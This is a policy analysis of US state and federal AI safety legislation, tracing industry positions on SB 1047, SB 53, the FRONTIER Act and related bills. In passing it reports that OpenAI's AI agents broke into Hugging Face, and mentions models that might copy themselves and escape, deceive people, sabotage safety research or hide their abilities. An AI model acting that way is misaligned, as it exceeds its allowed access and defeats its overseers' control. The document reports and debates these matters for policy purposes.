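Members of Congress have tried to legislate on AI. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which they then split into smaller bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved its share, but that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process". He and Trahan put the frontier safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on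 23 July. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action since the bill was referred to committee that day.

Calls for a slowdown from Amodei, Altman and other AI leaders in September did not make Congress act faster. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the House had one week left before its election break, and Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation couldn't be rushed. Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". According to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026), OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

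Congress may be more active in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a new law would probably still need Trump's signature.

There is a good argument for setting these rules at the federal level. Even Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House opposed, said at the December debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states dealt with matters such as fraud and children's safety. But that doesn't settle what a state should do while there are no federal rules. State laws have also given Congress something to copy, which seems to have helped the federal effort. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk in much the same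 terms as SB 53.

### A floor or a ceiling

The proposals in Congress since 2025 would treat state laws very differently.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Duration | Federal safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI-specific laws | Ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | Three years | Safety plans, incident reports, independent verification |
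| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date | Similar duties, plus emergency orders to suspend a model |
| Trahan's revised outline, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the bill | Full text not released | Wider incident reporting and new rules on AI that helps build AI |

The June draft drew immediate criticism. In Roll Call (2026), Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the floor set by state legislation into "a federal ceiling". A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause in court to strike down state laws.

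The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects than the draft, but its preemption would be permanent. States could still pass general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI, but they could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas the bill covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets.

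This would be a fairly high ceiling. A company that supported *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would be accepting much more regulation than any of the three states imposes. The bill would require developers to report stolen model weights or the loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt, which SB 53 does not. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an independent assessment, at least every six months, of whether their precautions were good enough. Illinois auditors check only whether a company followed its own plan. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

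It would still have real drawbacks for the states. Massachusetts could not require evaluations every 120 days, and California could not add OpenAI's proposed monitoring rule if a court decided it fell within one of the three areas. Federal officials could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the rules to smaller models that turned out to be dangerous. Developers would have at least a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, but the preemption clause has no delayed start. Read literally, it could cancel California's requirement well before the federal one began.

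Whistleblower protection is not among the three areas, so California's rules on it would probably survive. Those rules matter because the bill gives employees no way of their own to report violations, an omission Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed turning the ceiling into a floor. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Lau and colleagues noted reports that she might go ahead without him. A floor would also make it necessary to decide when a state law is "more protective", which can be difficult. If a state required reports sooner than federal law did but covered fewer kinds of incident, a company might need a court ruling to know whether the state law still applied.

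Apart from Anthropic, the companies have said little about which they prefer. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed a plan to mandate third-party safety reviews, as the FRONTIER Act would. But supporting those reviews doesn't show whether a company wants states to be able to demand more. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have mostly left the argument to trade associations, which want a single national standard.

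Once Trahan publishes a full text, each company can say whether it supports the floor, the ceiling or neither. Amodei's November proposal already commits Anthropic to a floor, so the company would have to explain any support for the original clause. OpenAI is less constrained. Backing a floor would mean it wants states to be able to go further even after Congress acts, while backing only a ceiling would mean it intended its encouragement to "raise the bar" to last only until then.

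## Why industry opposition softened after SB 1047

SB 1047 drew opposition from 165 companies and organizations, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A year later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September, listed only nine opponents of SB 53, four of which would have dropped their opposition in return for further changes. The two counts aren't fully comparable, because the committee recorded positions for a single hearing, but the difference is too large to be explained by counting methods alone.

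The developers' positions changed less uniformly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all became friendlier, to different degrees. Google had taken no public position on SB 53 by the time Newsom signed it, and Microsoft and Amazon said little or nothing. xAI went from Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 to silence. A good explanation has to account for the companies that stayed quiet as well as those that changed position.

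### How far the text of SB 53 moved

Legislators made SB 53 stricter before softening it. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported on 16 July that the Assembly privacy committee had added third-party audits despite industry objections. In an earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the committee's staff defended the audits by comparing developers who assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. The audits would not be required until 2030, so that an auditing industry had time to develop.

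The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which released a weaker version on 29 August. Wiener's amendments of 5 September weakened it again. The table compares the bill after the July hearing with the law Newsom signed.

| | After the July hearing | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue that triggers the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
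| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| A model crossing one of the developer's own danger thresholds | Reportable the first time | Not reportable |
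| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney general | Legislature, with advice from a state department |

Nearly every change to the bill favored companies, though they lost one protection. The July version gave developers 30 days to correct a minor, unknowing violation before they faced a penalty, but the signed law has no grace period.

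Committee staff wrote that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns", but nobody has taken credit for individual edits. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported on 27 August that Wiener was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had taken part in the discussions. He also said that Anthropic gave technical assistance and that Wiener talked to TechNet.

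Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team on whistleblower protections, raising concerns about leaked trade secrets and bad publicity. The final text greatly reduced the number of people who could claim those protections.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reasonably believes that a developer's activities "pose a specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's other rules. Neither test requires harm to have happened, so the Public Press went too far in concluding that employees generally have no protection until somebody has been hurt. The more serious loss is that an engineer outside the safety team who notices the same danger isn't covered, and has to rely on California's general protection for reports of illegal conduct.

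### Anthropic's requests, one year on

Anthropic (2024) asked for six major changes and nine minor ones in its letter about SB 1047. The letter is the most detailed public list of what any of these companies wanted, so it can be used to measure how far California moved towards the industry.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 53 as signed | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or broken frameworks, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Penalties for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and broken frameworks; the state sets no safety standard | Yes |
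| Count the quality of a framework when judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | No such clause | No |
| No Frontier Model Division | Existing agencies receive reports and enforce the law | Yes |
| No rules on uniform pricing | None | Yes |
| No identity checks on cloud customers | None | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements about a framework or failures to follow it | Also protects reports of catastrophic danger | Partly |
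| Do not demand fully precise and reproducible tests | Developers choose their own tests | Yes |
| Make sure outsiders can test a model before release | Sharing a model for evaluation does not count as deploying it | Yes |
| No perjury or criminal penalties | Civil penalties only | Yes |
| Exclude national security operations and drop a vague catch-all harm | Excludes lawful federal activity; lists three specific kinds of conduct | Yes |
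| Publish a redacted framework and keep a copy for five years | Developers publish it and keep redacted information for five years | Yes |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Covers employees only | Yes |
| Set a cost threshold at which a fine-tuned model counts as new | No cost threshold | No |
| Do not order developers to delete a model | No such remedy | Yes |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly |

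SB 53 met twelve of the fifteen requests fully or nearly so. It is even milder in one respect than Anthropic's proposal, which would have let the state act against an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 gives the attorney general no new power to stop such a risk and provides only for penalties after a developer has broken a rule.

The core of Anthropic's proposal was a liability clause. The closest provision in SB 53 is a legislative finding that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Because the law preserves all existing rights to sue, a victim's lawyer might quote this finding, but the finding contains no instructions for courts.

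The table is a poor measure of Anthropic's influence. Wiener designed SB 53 as a disclosure bill, so he had no reason to bring back the cloud checks or the pricing rules. Most of the requests were already met by July 2025, though the removal of contractors and the exemption for federal activity came later. The bill's $100 million revenue threshold is clearer evidence of influence. In July, committee staff noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned that figure in its transparency proposal, published nine days before the hearing at which they added it to the bill.

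### Narrower bills and familiar duties

The simplest explanation is that companies objected less to SB 53 because it required less of them than SB 1047. If so, opposition should have fallen as the text became milder, most of all among companies whose complaints Wiener had addressed. It should also have returned whenever a legislature proposed something stricter.

Meta fits this explanation. It had complained mainly about liability for models it couldn't control, and it changed its tone once a bill left that liability out. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after the September amendments. The Public Press reported that OpenAI lobbied Hochul in late 2025 to align New York's RAISE Act with SB 53, which is consistent with OpenAI accepting the California text but not New York's. OpenAI and Google opposed the stricter rules that Massachusetts senators proposed in 2026.

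The trade associations CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet had softened their position on SB 53 to "oppose unless amended" before the committee added the audits, and they didn't change it again when legislators removed the audits. Wiener's switch from safety mandates to disclosure may explain why they softened, but the later cuts to the bill can't, because the associations had already softened by then.

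The companies and their associations had also bargained for some of the narrowing. KQED made much the same point in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. To that extent, the softening was the end of a negotiation in which the industry won most of what it wanted, and its views on regulation may hardly have changed.

A related explanation is that SB 53 mostly required things that companies were already doing. Legislators wrote in the law's findings that the major developers had made publishing a safety framework an industry best practice, though not all of them reported consistently. If so, a company should soften its opposition after it adopts a framework or signs the EU Code of Practice, and companies that have done neither should remain opposed.

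Companies' familiarity with safety frameworks does not by itself explain why their opposition softened. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and that 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish theirs. OpenAI still opposed SB 1047 that August. The bill's additional requirements, including outside audits and a legal standard of reasonable care, evidently mattered more than the familiarity of its central duty.

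The EU Code explains the softened opposition even less well. Meta refused to sign it but spoke well of SB 53 two months later. Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it and said almost nothing about SB 53. OpenAI did cite the Code, but to argue that the company should be exempt from state requirements.

### The veto, the expert report and the failed moratorium

Newsom's veto could also have changed companies' minds by leading to a better-argued bill. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described SB 53 as trying to carry out independent experts' recommendations without alarming industry critics. If the experts' report persuaded companies, one would expect them to have changed their positions after it was published in June 2025 and to have accepted the measures it recommended.

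Industry didn't accept some of the main recommendations in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The report said that transparency was not sufficient by itself and that outside assessment of risks was essential, but industry objected to audits and resisted the broader whistleblower protection the report suggested. CalChamber and its allies quoted the report on developer size, where it supported them. Industry seems to have cited the report where it was useful rather than been persuaded by it.

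The veto message probably had more effect. In it, Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and promised that the state would not abandon its responsibility. Companies could see in late 2024 that he was likely to sign a successor bill, which gave them more reason to try to influence that bill than to oppose every one. Senator Scott Wiener's office also had an incentive to present SB 53 as the governor's own policy, and after the bill passed, it described SB 53 as enacting the recommendations of Newsom's experts.

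Until 1 July 2025, companies could also hope that Congress would block state AI rules. On that day, the Senate voted down a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. If that vote changed companies' behavior, those that most wanted preemption should have become more accommodating afterward, while Anthropic, which had opposed the moratorium, should have had no need to.

OpenAI's record closely fits this explanation. It asked the federal government for relief from state laws in March 2025, but by August it was asking Newsom to shape California's rules around existing commitments. Lehane gave almost the same explanation in 2026 when he described reverse federalism. A company's account of its own motives deserves some suspicion, but this one is more credible because it isn't especially flattering.

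Google doesn't fit this explanation well, because it had also asked for preemption and still took no public position on SB 53. OpenAI's support for the RAISE Act is also hard to explain this way. OpenAI welcomed the law eight days after President Trump's December 2025 executive order gave companies new reason to hope that federal officials would defeat state laws. It may have doubted that the order would succeed, or considered the amended New York law mild enough to accept regardless of the order.

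The events of 2025 happened too close together for their timing to show which of these explanations is right. The experts reported on 17 June, the Senate voted on 1 July, Wiener announced his rewritten bill on 9 July, and the trade associations sent a letter about it on 12 July. Any or all of the earlier events could have influenced the associations.

### Public pressure and incidents

Companies might have softened their opposition because voters wanted regulation and opposing it openly had become embarrassing. If so, we would expect companies to shift soon after bad publicity, those with the worst publicity to shift most, and companies to ask for rules related to whatever went wrong.

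There is little sign that public opinion softened the industry's opposition in 2025. The Public Press cited a survey by TechEquity, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, in which 70 percent of Californians favored strong AI laws. But Transformer reported that SB 1047 also had wide public support across the political spectrum in 2024, when most of the large developers fought it. If public opinion was much the same in both years, it can't explain why companies behaved differently.

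Pressure is a stronger explanation for 2026. In August, a month after its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 and proposed a monitoring rule that closely matched that breach. None of the other explanations accounts for both the date and the content of that request. OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits is harder to attribute to pressure because it came two months before the breach. Lehane did say that government oversight would increase public confidence in AI, and OpenAI was criticized that spring over its president's political donations. Those may have been reasons to look cooperative, but they don't explain why OpenAI accepted audits in particular.

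### Advantage over smaller rivals

SB 1047 would have imposed heavier fixed costs than SB 53, and rich companies can bear such costs most easily. Yet almost all of the large developers that took a position on SB 1047 criticized or opposed it. This suggests that opposition didn't soften mainly because large companies can afford to comply and their smaller competitors can't, as critics of regulation often suspect.

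They should also have resisted the higher revenue threshold. Legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million, which spared more of the companies that might one day compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Public Press counted five Bay Area companies that the final bill would regulate: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. That count overlooks the lighter duties on smaller frontier developers, but it shows that the main burden falls on companies that can all afford to comply.

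Anthropic had proposed exempting smaller developers, and OpenAI asked Newsom to protect startups, which doesn't fit well with the explanation that large companies accepted regulation to burden smaller competitors. The trade associations did want the bill to cover small developers of powerful models, as this explanation would predict, but they argued for this while opposing the bill. The motive would make more sense for OpenAI's 2026 monitoring proposal, but only if legislators also applied the rule to small developers.

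An advantage over other large companies is a more plausible motive. Anthropic already disclosed a good deal and stood to gain if its rivals had to do the same. That could help explain why it endorsed the bill first, but not why companies that disclosed less became friendlier to it.

### What Illinois and Massachusetts add

Illinois and Massachusetts both sought more from companies than California did. OpenAI supported yearly audits in Illinois, although California legislators had removed similar audits, which would not have begun until 2030, from SB 53 to satisfy opponents. The narrowing of bills alone does not explain that support. Two months after supporting the Illinois audits, OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts plan for independent evaluations every 120 days.

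OpenAI supported the Illinois bill but fought the Massachusetts proposal that summer. If it had supported the Illinois bill only because it had given up on preemption, it should have looked for a way to support the Massachusetts bill too, since Congress still hadn't passed anything. Public pressure can't easily explain the difference either, because OpenAI fought the Massachusetts bill after the Hugging Face breach, when that pressure was stronger than before.

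The Illinois bill lets the developer, whose framework the auditor takes as given, decide what counts as safe, while the Massachusetts bill leaves that decision to outside evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the California committee that added audits to SB 53, told the July 2025 hearing that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them. OpenAI accepted that arrangement in Illinois, even with an audit requirement. SB 1047 went further because a court could have found a developer's precautions unreasonable even if the developer had followed its plan.

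This explanation fits OpenAI's record on state bills better than the idea that it will accept any mild law, but it fits other cases less well. OpenAI signed the EU Code, under which European officials can question a company's own criteria for acceptable risk. Anthropic supported the Massachusetts evaluations, so it was willing to go further than OpenAI. Google opposed them and has hardly been friendlier to state laws than it was in 2024, so it is doubtful that its opposition softened at all.

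The evidence suggests that opposition softened in 2025 mainly because of the move to a disclosure law and, for OpenAI, also because the moratorium failed. The breach at Hugging Face best explains OpenAI's August 2026 request. A wish to burden startups explains very little. But the effect of narrowing the bill can't be separated from the effect of requiring familiar duties, because Wiener narrowed the bill largely by bringing it closer to what the leading developers already did.

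Private messages between the companies and Wiener's office might show which changes mattered most to them. The Public Press requested legislative records that could reveal who had influenced SB 53. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and organizations had sent to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. The committee cited an exemption that allowed, but did not require, it to withhold them.

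## Do the companies' positions match what they say about AI risk?

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Google criticized it, and Anthropic tried to narrow it. A company can ask for some forms of regulation without promising to accept every bill, though critics see these positions as hypocritical.

A fair test needs a specific statement, such as a company's request for outside audits or its promise to do a particular thing. If the company later opposes a bill that would require the same thing, the test is whether its stated objection explains the difference. For example, a preference for federal auditors would explain why a company opposed state audits in 2024, but not why it opposed federal ones a year later.

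Companies that say little about AI risk can more easily take positions that match their statements. Yann LeCun called existential risk an illusion while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, so his opposition to SB 1047 was consistent with his stated views. That consistency isn't evidence that Meta was more careful than OpenAI.

### Altman's two testimonies

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licenses. The agency would set safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself and escaping. Independent experts would audit compliance.

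SB 1047 also required tests and outside audits, but it was milder than Altman's plan in that developers would not have needed the state's permission to train or release a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed in June 2024 that the bill did not create a licensing regime. OpenAI still opposed it, and Kwon's reason was that the federal government should do the regulating. That doesn't contradict Altman's 2023 testimony, in which he asked Congress for a national agency.

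Kwon's objection to state regulation implies that OpenAI should have welcomed similar rules from Congress. But the federal bills he listed offered voluntary standards, research and education. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies could release powerful models. He was discussing national policy, so Kwon's objection can't explain the change.

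It seems more likely that Altman had changed his mind by 2025 than that his positions were consistent. He could reply that licensing a company is different from approving each of its products. That is true, but his 2023 proposal would have required a license for the work itself, which is in some ways a stricter control than approval before release. By 2025, Chinese developers had caught up a good deal and the new administration disliked regulation. Those are understandable reasons to want lighter rules, but neither makes a catastrophe less likely.

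OpenAI's position changed again in 2026, when its June blueprint called for mandatory national rules and independent assessments. But in October, Altman told Politico that he favored a "lighter touch regulatory stance" and that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), which quotes the interview, argues that the industry welcomes regulation only when it designs the rules itself. The two positions are compatible if Altman wants strict rules against catastrophes and tolerance for smaller harms, but the quoted remarks don't make clear whether he meant that.

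### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman's first testimony, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman; Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

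The statement is often cited against the companies, but it is poor evidence of inconsistency because it doesn't propose any policy that a bill could have required. Someone could sign it and want an international treaty, a research program or a federal agency rather than a state law.

Signing the statement does make it harder to argue that catastrophic risk is too speculative to legislate about. Kwon never argued this for OpenAI. Google came closer in June 2024, when its policy head, Alice Friend, reportedly complained in a letter that SB 1047 would do little about known risks. A year earlier Hassabis, Google's most senior AI scientist, had signed the statement, which said that a risk nobody had yet experienced deserved the same priority as nuclear war. Friend's letter is public only in summary, and she may have made a narrower point, but as reported, Google's objection doesn't fit well with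 the statement.

### The promises made at the White House and in Seoul

The companies' voluntary commitments are more useful because they list actions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made promises at the White House on 21 July 2023. Sixteen companies made further promises at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, with xAI joining the other six large developers. Several of the promises closely resemble duties in SB 1047.

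| Voluntary promise | Closest duty in SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|
| Test models inside and outside the company before release (White House) | Test for the risk of critical harm before using or releasing a model |
| Protect unreleased model weights (White House) | Have cybersecurity protections in place before training |
| Publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk (Seoul) | Write, follow and publish a safety framework |
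| Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds (Seoul) | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |

As the last row shows, the companies promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. That sounds at least as demanding as anything in SB 1047, but each company would set its own thresholds and judge whether it had stayed below them. Under the bill, a court could have decided that a risk was unreasonable even if the developer disagreed.

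A company could sensibly make the promise and still object to letting a court decide, but OpenAI didn't give that reason in 2024. Kwon instead cited the White House commitments as a sign that the federal approach was working. That was an odd argument against a law, because the companies had said in 2023 that they intended those commitments to last only until regulation covering substantially the same issues took effect.

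The Seoul commitments also required signatories to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit. xAI released only a draft, which applied to unspecified future models, and promised a final version within three months but took about six.

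All seven large developers therefore published something in time, a fair result for an unenforceable promise. But when California legislators passed SB 1047 in August 2024, four of the seven had no published framework, only a promise to write one. Companies have also continued to prefer voluntary promises. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the companies that signed a new accord at the White House. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* described the accord as voluntarily holding them to "robust internal controls".

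### The critics who used to work at OpenAI

The best-known charge of inconsistency came from William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI. On 22 August 2024, the day after Kwon's letter, they wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both legislative chambers. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they said they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, honestly and responsibly. They were "disappointed but not surprised" that it opposed SB 1047. They wrote that Altman had often called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

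They argued that OpenAI had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul, and that SB 1047 differed mainly in making companies prove they were keeping their promises. This is largely right about testing and safety frameworks, but it leaves out the requirements to report incidents within 72 hours and undergo yearly audits, which went further than those promises.

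They wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-4 early in India, in violation of its own safety procedures, and had told departing staff to give up the right to criticize it or risk losing equity worth millions of dollars. If a company has broken its own rules, its voluntary commitments are a weaker substitute for law. They also dismissed the threat that developers would leave California, because OpenAI had said something similar about the EU's AI Act in 2023 and stayed in Europe.

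Other parts of the letter were weaker. Saunders and Kokotajlo quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation". Their source was a lawsuit by Elon Musk, which quotes a private email Altman sent him in 2015, before OpenAI existed. That email is hardly a public commitment to support a bill nine years later. Saunders and Kokotajlo also claimed that Congress had explicitly refused to pass meaningful AI regulation, but the article they linked to was about one Republican leader, Steve Scalise.

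OpenAI replied that it strongly disagreed with what it called a mischaracterization of its position, and pointed to Kwon's letter. The reply was a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI opposed all regulation, but it didn't address the claims about GPT-4 in India or the exit agreements.

In August 2026, Miles Brundage, who also used to work at OpenAI, accused AI companies more broadly of complaining about a race while fighting the rules that might restrain it. He mentioned their recent attempts to overturn state laws, probably meaning the renewed push for preemption in late 2025, since the Senate had rejected the ten-year moratorium more than a year earlier. Brundage has a stake in the argument because he founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of the leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent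 safety audits*).

His criticism applies to some companies more than others. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, while OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state rules. By 2026 OpenAI was praising state laws, but its president was still funding a super PAC that wanted Congress to override them.

### What can be said for the companies

A company can want regulation and still think a particular bill is bad, but it can be hard to tell a real objection from an excuse. One useful sign is whether the company says what would change its mind. Anthropic listed the amendments it wanted to SB 1047 and became more supportive of the bill when legislators made many of them. Kwon requested no amendments. Saunders and Kokotajlo drew the same contrast, though they disliked some of the changes Anthropic had won.

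Competition is a better defense than critics usually allow. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* describes a scenario in which OpenAI delays a model for six months of safety testing while Anthropic and Google continue at full speed. OpenAI might lose its lead without making the world any safer. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that executives and researchers increasingly thought they couldn't safely slow down on their own. In an interview cited by The Next Web, a Google DeepMind employee asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

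This explains why a company might ask for a law requiring precautions that it won't take alone. It is a much less convincing reason to prefer Congress to California. SB 1047 would have applied to any developer doing business in the state, which in practice meant all of OpenAI's large American rivals. Chinese companies might have ignored it, but they might ignore a federal law too.

The companies were also right that early rules can be wrong, and the Assembly committee's staff found an example. Under the June 2024 text of SB 1047, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation that brought a model under the bill. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety after that much fine-tuning. They cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens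 (fragments of text). OpenAI had said that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about 65 million times less text.

Legislators later changed the threshold. The example shows that a company worried about catastrophe could still have had good technical reasons to oppose a draft of SB 1047. Meta and the AI Alliance raised such objections. OpenAI knew as much as anyone about fine-tuning, but Kwon's letter doesn't mention it.

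### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's record on state bills looks better than OpenAI's. But Anthropic should also be judged on whether its actions match what it says about AI risk, and it does worst on its own safety framework.

Anthropic pledged in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause developing more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Two years later it endorsed SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that doesn't include the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

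SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Nothing indicates that Anthropic dropped the pledge to escape the law, and fear of falling behind is enough to explain the change. But SB 53 binds a company only to its current framework, so Anthropic had removed a promise that California might otherwise have been able to enforce. Amodei's 2024 warning about laws that require only transparency applies here, since his own company weakened a strong commitment under such a law.

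The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. That promise had no exception for close races. Anthropic might say that it sets the thresholds and has not crossed them, but it made the promise in advance to bind itself when stopping became expensive.

Anthropic's best answer is that it wants a law to do what it won't do alone, and its federal proposal supports this. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, wrote that the company wants the Commerce Department to be able to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards, using an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request. He also said that any preemption of state safety laws should be "scalpel-like" and come only with a very strong federal standard. thezvi replied that the draft bill Anthropic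 had circulated in September 2026 did not contain such a standard, and that offering the draft as an opening position was a bad sign. This criticism is fair, because negotiators normally open by asking for more than they expect to get.

### What they asked California for in October 2026

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further safeguards for the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI sent proposals the following month, and both asked for measures they had resisted or declined to support in 2024. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), a report in Russian, compares the two proposals.

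| | Anthropic, 15 October | OpenAI, 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a dangerous model | The attorney general could ask a court to suspend its release, internal use or further development | Developers would have to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluation of developers' safety claims, with published results | Yearly compliance audits, plus technical assessments when serious risks appear |
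| Other requests | Risk reports at least every six months; a state-run fund to pay evaluators | Common evaluation standards, written with NIST |

The court-ordered suspension is the biggest change for Anthropic. Amodei had worried in 2024 that a similar power in SB 1047 was open to overreach, and as late as the summer of 2026 Anthropic wanted only the federal government to be able to block a model. It now wanted California to have that power too, but only after an independent evaluator had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. That condition partly addresses Amodei's earlier worry. The Massachusetts proposal that Anthropic had supported gave evaluators an incentive to please the companies that hire them, and the evaluation fund would reduce that incentive.

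OpenAI's requests are closer still to SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability and yearly outside audits. But OpenAI argued that there is no universal off switch, and that an emergency might instead call for isolating an agent, cutting its network access or suspending a service. It also argued that duties should fall on whoever controls the relevant operation, since a developer can't always stop copies of an open-weight model that other people are running. SB 1047 had already limited its shutdown duty to models under the developer's control.

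These proposals bring both companies' positions much closer to their warnings. In 2024, OpenAI objected that states shouldn't regulate catastrophic risk, a view it has since abandoned. But a company gives up little by making a proposal to an agency. Newsom's order created no new duties, and OpenAI had opposed Massachusetts's plan for frequent independent evaluations that summer. Support for a specific bill with enforceable penalties would be better evidence that the companies' positions match their warnings.

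### Whether OpenAI broke its own framework

A company can also welcome a law and then fail to follow it. Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it.

The dispute was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework calls for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

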